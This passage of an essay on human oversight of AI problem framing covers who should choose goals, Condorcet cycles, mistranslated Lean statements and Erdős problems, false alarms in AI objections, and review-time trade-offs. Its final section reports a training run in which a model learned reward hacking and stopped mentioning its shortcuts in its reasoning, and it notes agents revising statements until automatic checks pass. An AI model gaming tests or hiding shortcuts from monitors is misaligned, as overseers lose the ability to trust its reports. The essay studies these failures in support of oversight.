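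If the pattern in these studies extends to framing, an overseer who receives a finished problem statement is more likely to lose skill at framing than one who answers a system's questions about the problem. But managers may have little of this skill to lose, since they seldom find out how another frame would have worked. Writing problem statements probably teaches them more about their own organisation than about framing. A manager who has to define the problem may call twenty patients and discover that many can't leave work, but might never make those calls if given a ready-made definition to approve.

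To separate loss of local knowledge from loss of skill, researchers could randomly assign hospital managers either to write problem statements or to approve AI-written ones for several months, then ask both groups to define and criticise new problems without AI. If the managers who had only approved statements did worse than the others on problems from their own hospital but equally well on problems from elsewhere, they would have lost local knowledge more than skill.

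A defender of AI framing could say that people give up skills all the time, and that few researchers regret no longer doing their statistics by hand. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, reply that such skills usually passed to other people, such as specialists and toolmakers, whom anyone could question. When AI takes over a task, it can leave no one who understands it. AI can also take over the checking, which would leave people no independent way to discover errors. This is a convincing reason for a society to preserve the skill of framing problems, but it doesn't require every manager to keep it.

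### The say over ends

Heidari, a computer scientist, and Mohseni, a philosopher, assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and ask what people should still do. Their test for delegating research has two parts. *Human understanding* requires that scientists can still explain, defend and contest the results, and keep the skills to do so. *Human direction* requires that accountable people judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes. Heidari and Mohseni would give the people affected authority over the goals and uses of research, and give researchers authority over its methods and interpretation.

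The two parts can come apart. Doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, and in an emergency Heidari and Mohseni would let AI carry out research that nobody yet understands. They would not let it choose the goals. Their paper is about science, but the reasoning behind human direction applies to hospitals and cities too, and it is the most careful version of the authority premise:

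1. The facts alone don't settle which problems are worth solving. That also depends on what people care about.
2. What people care about isn't completely fixed in advance. They partly work it out by discussing it with one another.
3. A decision about ends therefore gets its authority from how people reached it, as well as from whether it suits them.
4. An AI system that predicted their decision would bypass this process, so its choice would lack that authority even if it was correct.

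They compare this with an election. A computer might predict the winner with certainty, but announcing the prediction could not replace the vote.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Someone who thinks decisions matter only for their results will see no loss when a perfect predictor replaces a vote, and no experiment could prove them wrong. But most people would object if a government cancelled an election because it already knew the result, which suggests they value more than the outcome. The argument is weaker when people's wishes are settled and a mistake is easy to undo. An assistant can book someone's usual train seat without discussing it first, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine choices.

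The Princeton mathematician Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, reaches a similar conclusion from the recent wave of AI proofs. Mathematicians used to be able to avoid asking what their subject was for, because solving a famously hard problem was obviously important. Now that machines can produce proofs in large numbers, a result's difficulty no longer establishes its importance, and mathematicians have to decide openly what they value. Braverman doesn't consider this moving the goalposts, arguing that nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating if they lowered the price of gold after someone invented a way to make it.

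Braverman allows that AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but holds that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". Braverman calls the point categorical, so the better reading is that a machine can't make something matter to people by declaring that it does. If the point were that a machine can't find out what matters to people, it would be a prediction about ability, and it may be wrong. On the better reading the claim is true, but it is also true of other people. My doctor can't make me value a longer life over a more active one, though the doctor may guess correctly which I prefer. The claim explains why people are the standard for judging a frame, but showing that they should choose it themselves requires a further argument, such as the one from elections.

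#### If AI knows what people want

People often describe their own aims badly. De Freitas and colleagues note that consumers form many preferences only when they face a choice, and can't say what they would want from a product they have never encountered. Residents asked about traffic might likewise not mention a pedestrian crossing until it was gone. An AI system with data on similar towns could predict their regret better than they could.

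Language models have a related weakness, because they can draw only on preferences that somebody has put into words. But even if they overcame it, the best use of a good prediction would be to tell the residents before they decide. Heidari and Mohseni welcome systems that collect people's preferences and propose what to work on, as long as people can reject the proposals.

A harder difficulty is that a group may have no single aim for the system to know. Suppose three residents must choose one change to a road: a new car lane, a bus lane or wider pavements. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

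- The driver: car lane, bus lane, pavements.
- The bus passenger: bus lane, pavements, car lane.
- The parent: pavements, car lane, bus lane.

Two of the three prefer the car lane to the bus lane, two prefer the bus lane to the pavements, and two prefer the pavements to the car lane. Every option therefore loses to another. This is an example of Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French philosopher who described it. If the residents vote on two options and then compare the winner with the third, the result depends entirely on the order:

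| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car lane or bus lane | Car lane | Car lane or pavements | Pavements |
| Bus lane or pavements | Bus lane | Bus lane or car lane | Car lane |
| Pavements or car lane | Pavements | Pavements or bus lane | Bus lane |

Whoever sets the order can choose the winner without changing a vote or telling a lie. The residents could try to protect themselves by voting tactically. In the first row, for example, the driver can foresee that the pavements will win and prevent this by voting for the bus lane in the first vote. The bus lane then wins both votes. But if all three residents vote tactically, each order still produces a different winner, so whoever sets the order can still choose the outcome.

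An AI system that knew all three rankings would still have to choose an order or some other rule, because the rankings don't determine one. It could also decide the outcome by leaving an option out of the brief. Such cycles don't always occur. If the choice were between speed limits of 20, 30 and 40, and everyone preferred limits closer to their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite would win in any order, but only if it was on the list.

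The example also suggests that people would lose some of their say if they could only veto the result and not choose the frame. A veto protects them against bad plans but does much less to help them choose among good ones. Suppose all three residents would prefer any of the changes to leaving the road alone. If the system proposes one plan and asks them to accept or reject it, all three will accept, whichever plan it is. Their approval would show that they preferred the plan to doing nothing, but not that they would have chosen it together.

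A city official who set the order would have the same power, so the example applies to people as well as AI. It supports letting the residents see the alternatives and agree on how to choose before they know which option a rule will favour. They might also discuss the options and change their minds, or invent a fourth. An AI system could also suggest a fourth, perhaps better, option, but the residents would still have to decide whether it was a fair compromise.

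#### If approval is a formality

Even if a person must approve every AI-written frame, the AI could still be making the decision in practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes research in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and became more confident even after the AI had made mistakes, a pattern the researchers call "cognitive surrender". *AI Sprints* (2025) warns that a researcher who accepts a model's categories also accepts the assumptions behind them. For example, if a system sorts the causes of missed appointments into "forgetful" and "unmotivated" patients, someone may carefully correct the numbers in each group without asking whether clinic hours are part of the problem. Reviewers also tend to pay less attention when most of what they see is acceptable.

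Heidari and Mohseni admit that nobody can observe whether a person really chose a question that an AI system had ranked first, so they ask for a named person who can give reasons for adopting it and has real authority to reject it. This is better than requiring only a signature, but the person could get those reasons from AI. A stricter requirement would be that the person explain, without AI, what the chosen frame leaves out and who would be worse off because of it.

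The line can be blurred, even in their own paper. They disclose that Claude suggested the wording of the two-part test, which Heidari adopted with minor changes, while the thesis and the term "human direction" were Heidari's. People can adopt a suggestion and still understand and defend it, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that the origin of a frame is a poor guide to who has authority over it. A person could write a problem statement alone and impose it on everyone, and a community could freely choose one that an AI system had written. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) still proposes a useful way to record origin, which separates research problems that people formulated, those that AI substantially refined and those that AI originated.

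It therefore matters who approves the frame. *Beyond One User and One Model* reports that AI can let whoever controls it dominate a team's discussion. In the hospital, a manager who approves the system's frame satisfies a rule that a human must decide, but the patients may have had no part in choosing it. A system that interviewed 5,000 patients and presented their conflicting priorities to a patients' council might give patients more say than they have now, even if AI wrote all the options.

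## How evaluators could detect a bad framing

A patients' council with the authority to reject a frame still has to notice that the frame is bad. Ordinary checks on AI work don't help much with this. The clearest example is mathematics, where a program can check an answer perfectly without examining the question.

### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Mathematicians use the language Lean to write theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. When the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. But somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel can't check whether the translation matches what they meant.

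Small details can change a problem's meaning when it is translated into Lean. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found several test problems whose meaning had changed for this reason. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, give a subtler example. A textbook states that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix, which acts like the number 1 in multiplication. An AI agent's Lean version looks the same, but Lean's library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that doesn't have one. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity, so the translation is false although the original is true. Three human reviewers scored the translation's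 faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

A system may easily prove a translation that is weaker than the original problem, though it cannot prove a false one. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 from a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. The problem starts with several whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The values of 1/(*d* − 1) for each base *d* must add up to at least 1, as they do for 3, 4 and 7 (½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1). The question is whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

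The website's entry, reproduced in *Open-access mathematical research insights*, gives two versions of the problem. In the easier version, 1 counts as a power of every base, so with three bases the solver has three 1s to use. The harder version requires the bases to have no common factor and excludes the smallest powers, including the 1s.

Aristotle proved the easier version, which has a short proof. When all the powers are listed in order of size (1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on), their sums reach every whole number if each power is at most one more than the sum of those before it. For any power *N* on the list, the earlier powers of each base *d* add up to at least (*N* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding this up over all the bases gives at least *N* − 1, which is exactly enough. Without the 1s, the sums have gaps from the start and the argument fails.

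Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied within the hour that somebody first had to check that the statement was right. About three hours after the question, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained that the AI, Aristotle, had solved the easier of two versions and that its proof did not appear to help with the harder one. Bloom added that Erdős had asked the easier version in two problem collections from 1997, possibly by miswriting the harder one. Aristotle had therefore correctly solved the problem it received, and any framing error probably dated from 1997.

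### How often AI solves a different problem

The best count of such mismatches comes from a larger attempt at problems from the same website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on 700 problems listed as open. The agent's own checking step passed 212 answers, 12 of which were too ambiguous to grade. Mathematicians judged 137 of the other 200 wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 addressed the problem Erdős had intended.

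So 50 of the 63 correct answers, or 79 per cent, answered a different question. Most often this was because a technical term had several valid meanings and the researchers had not told the agent which one the website used. In other cases, Erdős or the website had left out a condition. For problem 75, the agent correctly solved a non-trivial question that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts found that Erdős's own wording was faulty.

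A bad statement often makes a hard problem easy, so the figure of 79 per cent doesn't mean that most of the 700 statements were faulty. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent misreads 70 of the 700 problems, or receives a faulty version of them, and can solve 70 per cent of these but only 2 per cent of the others. It then produces 49 correct answers to the wrong problem and about 13 to the right one, so a mismatch in a tenth of the problems accounts for almost four fifths of the successes. An evaluator should therefore be more suspicious of a frame when a supposedly hard problem turns out to be easy.

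Zhang and colleagues measured translation errors on 227 university-level textbook statements. An agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 198 of them into Lean code that compiled (passed Lean's automatic checks), but a majority of human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of these translations, or 27 per cent, had the wrong meaning. In a related experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages and let it try again. The number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number that two AI judges also accepted as faithful rose from 45 to 127. But the share of compiling statements that the judges rejected also rose, from 17 to 37 per cent. Revising translations to pass the automatic check produced more good ones, but made passing the check weaker evidence that a translation was good.

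Newer models make far fewer of these errors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each compiled about 95 per cent of the statements. Opus 5.5 and another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then reviewed the 54 outputs that an AI judge had rejected and classified only 4 as mistranslations. The true number may be higher, because nobody reviewed the outputs the judge had accepted and Opus 5.5 was partly checking its own work. The task was also much easier than framing a hospital's problem, since each textbook statement already had a fairly definite meaning.

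### Type III errors and the concealment premise

In 1957 the statistician Allyn Kimball used the phrase "error of the third kind" for giving the right answer to the wrong problem. Dunn applies this concept, the *Type III error*, to public policy. Collecting more data can reduce false positives and false negatives, but it does not correct a Type III error and may make people more confident in it.

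A proof checker rejects a wrong answer to the stated question, but it always passes a Type III error. This supports the concealment premise that later checks tend to miss framing errors. The errors can also last for years in material that experts use constantly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five popular Lean benchmarks, and their software certified 398 faults. The number of separate errors is smaller, because some versions share problems and half of the 398 come from a single flaw in how one benchmark stores its statements.

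These faults were hard to see from the scores. The researchers gave two AI provers 20 problems that were impossible as written, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 and the other solved 2. A reader of the original scores would have blamed the provers for failing to solve impossible problems. Other faulty statements are too easy and raise the scores, so the average can look reasonable even when a benchmark contains both kinds.

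However, knowledgeable people did catch framing errors in finished work. Bloom took hours to do so. Feng and colleagues' experts identified 50 mismatches before publication, but determining whether each answer addressed the intended problem and was new took longer than any other step. These examples don't show how many errors went unnoticed.

Outside mathematics, ordinary errors can also be hard to find, so framing errors may not be unusually well hidden. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models insert an error that undermined a central claim into each of 713 copies of machine learning papers. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, located the error in 39.1 per cent of cases when it could list ten suspicious passages, and in 19.2 per cent when it could list three. The concealment premise is therefore strongest where automatic checks are strongest. A proof checker catches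 every faulty step but can't detect a faulty question, whereas a reviewer of a research paper may miss either kind of error.

### Testing models on flawed questions

Evaluators could also ask an AI system to find faults in a problem statement. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) tested this with FaultyScience, a benchmark of more than 15,000 questions that have no valid answer, collected from about 100 students. One question gives a classifier's precision as 90 per cent, its recall as 85 per cent and its accuracy on a balanced dataset as 95 per cent, and the model has to calculate a score from the precision and recall. But that precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 88 per cent. GPT-4 calculated the score anyway, but found the contradiction when the researchers asked whether the question had a problem.

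The same thing happened across 1,000 test questions. The table gives the share of faults that each model recognised:

| Model | Asked only to answer | Also told to mention any problem | Asked whether the question had a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |

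All four models are old, but the contrast is still a reason for evaluators to try having the system examine the question as a separate task before it answers. In about a quarter of the GPT-4 failures that Ahn and colleagues examined, the model answered a part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest. Such an answer can look complete to a reader who has not compared it with the question.

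*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, based on mathematicians' own mistakes. It uses 99 problems that contributors had submitted to a benchmark and reviewers had rejected as contradictory, incomplete or without a unique answer. A model got credit only if it diagnosed the fault. Averaged over three attempts, GLM-5 did best with 49.5 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 43.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.6. But GLM-5 solved only 9.6 per cent of the hardest valid problems in the benchmark, compared with 30.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, which found fewer of the faults. Skill at solving problems is thus a poor guide to skill at noticing bad ones. Repeated attempts helped, since GLM-5 diagnosed 73.7 per cent of the faults in at least one of its three attempts.

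Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, tested 11 models on something closer to everyday requests: 4,623 faulty requests for recommendations, such as one for a book with type larger than 12 points when the catalogue doesn't record type size. The models noticed the fault 51.5 per cent of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did so 60.0 per cent of the time. Once they noticed a fault, they usually identified it correctly. They did worst when the request left out information they needed, which is worrying because most ill-structured problems also leave out needed information.

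None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, so current scores may be higher. A more lasting weakness is that the scores come only from faulty questions. They don't show how often a model would object to a sound question, and a model that always answered "yes" would have had a perfect score in the last column of the table.

### Why most objections may be false alarms

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The model received 240 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. When asked only to answer, it explicitly contested none of the false assumptions. When also prompted to point out any false assumption, it contested 74 per cent of them, but it also objected to 57 per cent of the sound questions. In one objection to a sound question, it claimed that Neosporin,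 an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

How useful such objections are depends on how common flawed questions are. Let *p* be the share of questions that are flawed, *h* the share of flawed questions that the model contests, and *f* the share of sound questions that it contests. The share of its objections that are right is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are flawed. The model would contest 74 of those and 513 of the 900 sound ones, so only 74 of its 587 objections, or 13 per cent, would be right. If it picked questions to contest at random, 10 per cent of its objections would be right.

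Wagner then added a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. Wagner had trained the probe on other questions whose faults were known. It selected the most suspicious 35 per cent of the questions, and only these received the instruction to challenge assumptions. The model now contested 42 per cent of the false assumptions and 14 per cent of the sound questions. The last column of the next table assumes that a person takes ten minutes to check each objection and always reaches the right verdict:

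| Method, for 1,000 questions with 100 flawed | Flawed questions contested | Sound questions contested | Objections that are right | Checking time per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks every question | – | – | – | 100 minutes |
| The model challenges every question | 74 | 513 | 13% | 79 minutes |
| The model challenges a random selection | 26 | 180 | 13% | 79 minutes |
| The model challenges questions the probe selects | 42 | 126 | 25% | 40 minutes |

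The probe roughly halves the time per flaw, but it leaves 58 of the 100 flawed questions unchallenged instead of 26. Which method is better depends on how much damage a missed flaw does. The gain also varies with *p*. If a quarter of the questions were flawed, as in the collection Wagner drew from, the probe would raise the share of objections that are correct from 30 to 50 per cent.

Even a correct objection may come with a wrong explanation. An automatic comparison with reference answers confirmed only about half of the model's explicit corrections of false assumptions, though it may have rejected some good ones that were worded differently. A second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, objected to 76 per cent of flawed questions and 78 per cent of sound ones, so without the probe its objections did not help tell the two apart. The pilot does not show how much better a leading model would do. A hospital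 that buys access to a commercial model usually can't read its activations, so it could not build such a probe.

Stronger models can have the same difficulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problem statements and their translations. It found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were right. Zhang and colleagues use a version of the formula above to explain why a judge's rejections become less reliable as the translations improve. A judge might wrongly reject 10 per cent of good translations and wrongly accept 10 per cent of bad ones. If 30 per cent of the translations are bad, 79 per cent of its rejections are right, but if 1 per cent are bad, only 8 per cent are. As AI systems get better at framing, their overseers will see more false alarms for every real fault and may stop taking them seriously.

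### Writing frames separately

Even without a known answer, evaluators could have several people write down what they think the problem is before anyone reads the AI's version. Differences between the versions show which assumptions to check. No study seems to have tested whether this catches more bad frames in AI work. Two findings support it indirectly. AI suggestions caused confirmation bias when people saw them first, and the chess players' eyes kept returning to their first idea.

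The method works only if the people make different mistakes. Suppose each of three people has a 50 per cent chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. If they rely on the same mistaken report, they may all miss it 50 per cent of the time, in which case the second and third people add nothing. People who know different things about the situation are therefore a better choice than people who, like the nine industrial designers, have all read the same documents.

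Using several AI systems may add less than it seems to. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7 per cent of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so requiring Gemini's agreement hardly changed the result. Much of that agreement may be correct, but the researchers warn against treating it as independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make similar errors.

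### Giving one question to many teams

A more laborious version gives many teams the same question and the same data. In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for lighter-skinned players.

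Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data in 2021 and argued that the main cause was an unclear question. Some teams had asked whether darker-skinned players get more red cards, and others whether referees give them more red cards because of their skin colour. The second question requires accounting for other differences between players, such as position. When Auspurg and Brüderl used one precise question, the results fell within a narrow range.

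If they are right, disagreement between teams is a good sign that a question has more than one meaning, which a single competent analysis would not have revealed. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the question is a good one, because the teams receive the same wording and data. For example, if the data omit patients who never managed to book an appointment, all 29 teams' analyses will omit them too.

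AI agents could make such studies much cheaper. But separate sessions of one model tend to start from similar ideas, as Deng and colleagues found with fitness products, so 29 sessions may provide only as much variety as a few teams would.

### Restating the problem

An evaluator can also reword the problem and see whether the solution changes. The evaluator needs to decide beforehand whether the new wording is meant to keep the same meaning. If it is, a different solution suggests that the system was reacting to the words, as the models did when Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with made-up names. If the new wording is meant to change the meaning, a different solution shows what depends on the choice of wording.

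Mathematics offers a clear example of the second case. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an AI agent's attempt at Erdős problem 741, which concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that it contains. That share may keep fluctuating instead of settling on one value, so "density" can mean an exact, upper or lower density. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open. A report that said only that AI had solved the problem would omit the most important choice, which is the kind of density used.

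Simple arithmetic can also expose a bad framing at a hospital. Suppose the hospital books 1,000 appointments and patients miss 100. An AI system proposes turning away 100 people who have missed appointments before, 40 of whom would have missed this one too. If nobody takes the empty slots, the hospital now has 900 bookings and 60 missed appointments. The share of missed appointments falls from 10 to 6.7 per cent, but the hospital sees 840 patients instead of 900. The plan therefore meets the goal "reduce missed appointments" but would fail if the goal were "see more patients".

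Restating a problem can also raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 sometimes gave different grades to equivalent translations, including a 10 and a 2 for two that were essentially identical. Lean proofs confirmed that nine pairs with different grades were equivalent. An evaluator should therefore first run the original wording several times to see how much the answer varies without rewording. Rewording also can't expose an assumption that every version contains. "Reduce missed appointments" and "improve attendance" both assume that patients should come to the hospital, when some may only need a phone call.

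### Asking what would show that the frame is wrong

Evaluators can check a formal statement by looking for a case that meets every condition but still gives the wrong result. The set containing only the zero matrix was such a case. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' software searches for these cases automatically and found 79 counterexamples across the benchmark versions. It also looks for conditions that nothing can satisfy. Any conclusion follows from such conditions, so a prover can succeed without doing any of the intended work.

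Nobody seems to have tested the method on open-ended problems. An evaluator could ask for a plan that meets the stated target but that the people affected would hate, such as turning patients away. For the Germanwings door, the equivalent would have been a case where the lock works perfectly and the danger is already inside the cockpit. This request is more specific than general advice to question the framing, which did little for people working on insight problems. However, it finds only failures that somebody can imagine, and finding one doesn't show how likely it is.

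Evaluators can also ask what evidence would count against a framing. A manager who believes patients miss appointments because they forget them could write down such evidence beforehand, for instance that most of those who missed one had read the reminder that morning. Otherwise, a modest improvement from reminders would seem to confirm the belief.

### Running a small trial

Some faults appear only when somebody tries to solve the problem. The child's bicycle seat was one example, and the attempt on the 700 Erdős problems exposed such faults on a large scale. Feng and colleagues planned to propose revised wording for the problems where a correct answer had missed Erdős's intention. In Si and colleagues' experiment, AI research ideas lost their lead over human ones only after researchers had spent about 100 hours on each. That experiment was more about the quality of ideas than framing errors,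 but it suggests that trying to carry out an idea can reveal faults that a careful reader would miss.

The number of steps an attempt took can also help evaluators spot a bad framing. When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages, the two AI judges accepted 82.9 per cent of the translations it finished in one or two steps, but only 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24. The long runs may simply have involved harder statements, but the agent may also have kept changing the statement until Lean accepted it, so it makes sense for evaluators to check long runs first.

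A trial tests a frame only if it includes an option from outside that frame. Comparing two kinds of reminder would show which works better but nothing about evening clinics. Trials are also poor at detecting value-based errors. They can show how many more patients attend in the evening, but not whether the increase justifies asking nurses to work late.

### A procedure for one hospital

These methods detect different faults, so an evaluator could combine several, though nobody has tested the combination. Suppose an AI system has written this brief: "Patients miss appointments because they forget. Reduce the share of missed appointments from 10 per cent to 7 by sending more reminders, and stop booking anyone who has missed two."

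1. Before showing anyone the brief, ask a receptionist, a nurse and a patient to write separately what is going wrong, what would count as an improvement and what the hospital must not change.
2. Compare their answers with the brief and sort the differences into claims about what is true and claims about what matters. "Patients forget" is a claim of fact. "Stop booking anyone who has missed two" involves both, because its effect on attendance is a fact, but whether the hospital may turn those people away is a question of values.
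3. In a separate session, ask an AI system whether the brief contains a mistake. Look up each objection before changing anything, since most may be false alarms.
4. Check the claims of fact in the cheapest way available. Phone 20 randomly chosen patients who missed an appointment and ask why. If a tenth of such patients share a particular reason, there is an 88 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. Call in the evening as well, or the sample will leave out people who can't answer the phone at work.
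5. Look for a plan that meets the target and helps nobody. Here the number of patients seen exposes one, so add it to the brief as a second measure.
6. Take the disagreements about values to the patients' council, along with the alternatives and an estimate of how many people would lose access under each.
7. If the cause is still in doubt, run a trial that could prove the brief wrong. Send everyone reminders and use a lottery to decide who is offered an evening appointment. If patients miss 8 per cent of daytime appointments and 4 per cent of evening ones, about 550 appointments in each group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Agree beforehand on how large a difference would change the plan.
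8. Repeat the comparison in step 2 whenever the system changes the brief. If it starts leaving out patients who have no phone number on file, for example, the share of missed appointments may fall simply because the hospital has stopped counting some of the people who miss them.

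## Framing compared with other places to spend human attention

The eight steps of the hospital procedure could take several days of staff time. The hospital could instead spend that time watching the AI system work, testing the finished schedule, or tracking what happens to patients once clinics adopt it. Framing should take priority only if an hour spent on it prevents more harm than an hour spent on the alternatives.

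### What an hour of review is worth

Some reviews take much longer than others, so the formula for the value of an hour's checking needs one addition, which is to divide by the time the review takes:

*V* = *p* × *L* × *g* × *m* / *h*

As before, *p* is the chance of an error at that point, *L* the loss if it passes, *g* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *m* the chance that no other check would. The new term, *h*, is the length of the review in hours. All the numbers in this table are invented:

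| Point of oversight | *p* | *L* | *g* | *m* | *h* | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 0.10 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Process | 0.15 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Output | 0.20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Use | 0.10 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.3 |

The process scores badly here mostly because an agent's record of its actions takes three hours to read. The frame ranks first if people catch 30 per cent of bad frames, but at 20 per cent its value falls to 1.8, below the output's. The two are equal at about 22 per cent. Most published detection rates for bad frames describe AI models, so nobody knows whether a hospital manager would catch more or less than that. The other figures are just as uncertain. If all four guesses in the first row were double the true figures, the true value would be a sixteenth of 2.7.

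Even with these numbers, reviewers shouldn't spend all their time on the frame. Suppose a second hour on the frame catches 30 per cent of the faults that the first hour missed. That hour is then worth 1.9, slightly less than a first hour on the output, so a reviewer with two hours should spend one on each.

A quick look at the brief can prevent more loss per hour than either. If ten minutes with the brief catches only 10 per cent of bad frames, it prevents an average loss of 0.9 units, or 5.4 units an hour. Briefs are short, which is a large practical advantage. But some faults don't show in the brief, and finding those may mean phoning patients.

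### Whether early mistakes cost the most

Software engineers have long had a reason to think that *L* is large for framing errors. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), Barry Boehm drew on data from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. A mistake in the requirements that takes 1 unit of money or effort to fix while the team is still writing them takes 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. On large projects, the increase could reach a hundredfold before delivery. Late fixes take more because changing one sentence in a specification can then mean changing hundreds of lines of code, along with tests and manuals.

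Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that nearly every source for this rule led back to Boehm's book or related work. One table that they examined listed nine sources as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's had real project data behind it, and several of the others were made-up examples. They then tested the rule on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time in minutes. For mistakes made in the requirements, the times were:

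| Where the team removed the mistake | Median time | Time that 90% of fixes stayed within |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 min | 42 min |
| Design review | 10 min | 34 min |
| Code inspection | 13 min | 45 min |
| Unit test (one component) | 10 min | 40 min |
| Integration test (components together) | 33 min | 95 min |
| System test (the whole product) | 24 min | 126 min |

If Boehm's ratio had held, the 13 minutes would have become almost 11 hours by the testing stage. Menzies and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the times in the table. Across all kinds of mistake, they found only one significant increase, in which planning errors took three times as long to fix in unit tests as in an early review. The times varied so much from one mistake to the next that a doubling or tripling could have gone undetected, and the slowest fixes do suggest one. But the data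 rule out anything close to a fiftyfold increase for these projects.

The projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and all used the same development process, which includes several rounds of review and has managers settle the goals before work starts. The data end at delivery and don't include how serious each mistake was. Menzies and colleagues mention industry experts who reported ratios of 117 and 137 between fixes after delivery and early fixes on large projects, though without the underlying data. They suggest that modern tools may have made late changes easier, and that the old rule may still hold for very large systems.

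For framing, the most informative figure is how short the fixes were. A company that has built the wrong product can't correct that in 24 minutes, so most of these mistakes were probably local, such as a missing field on a form, in projects whose purpose was sound. The study therefore undermines the general rule that early errors take longer to fix, but it provides little evidence about the rare error that invalidates a whole project.

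It also measures only the work of repair. The loss from a bad frame includes both that work and any harm done before anyone notices, and AI affects the two differently. Suppose 60 of the 100 units of loss in the invented example are rework. If an agent can redo the work overnight for almost nothing, *L* falls to 40 and an hour spent on the frame is worth about 1.1, well below an hour spent on the output if the loss there stays the same. But an agent can't undo a missed diagnosis or the Germanwings crash. The case for checking the frame early is therefore much weaker for a report that somebody can regenerate than for a policy that will soon affect patients.

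### When the frame is right and the system misbehaves

An AI system can receive a sound problem statement, understand it, and still do something else. Developers often train AI models by rewarding answers that score well, and a model can learn shortcuts that raise its score, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This is called *reward hacking*.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts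 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 per cent, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so it can't be used to estimate how often released models do this. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less.

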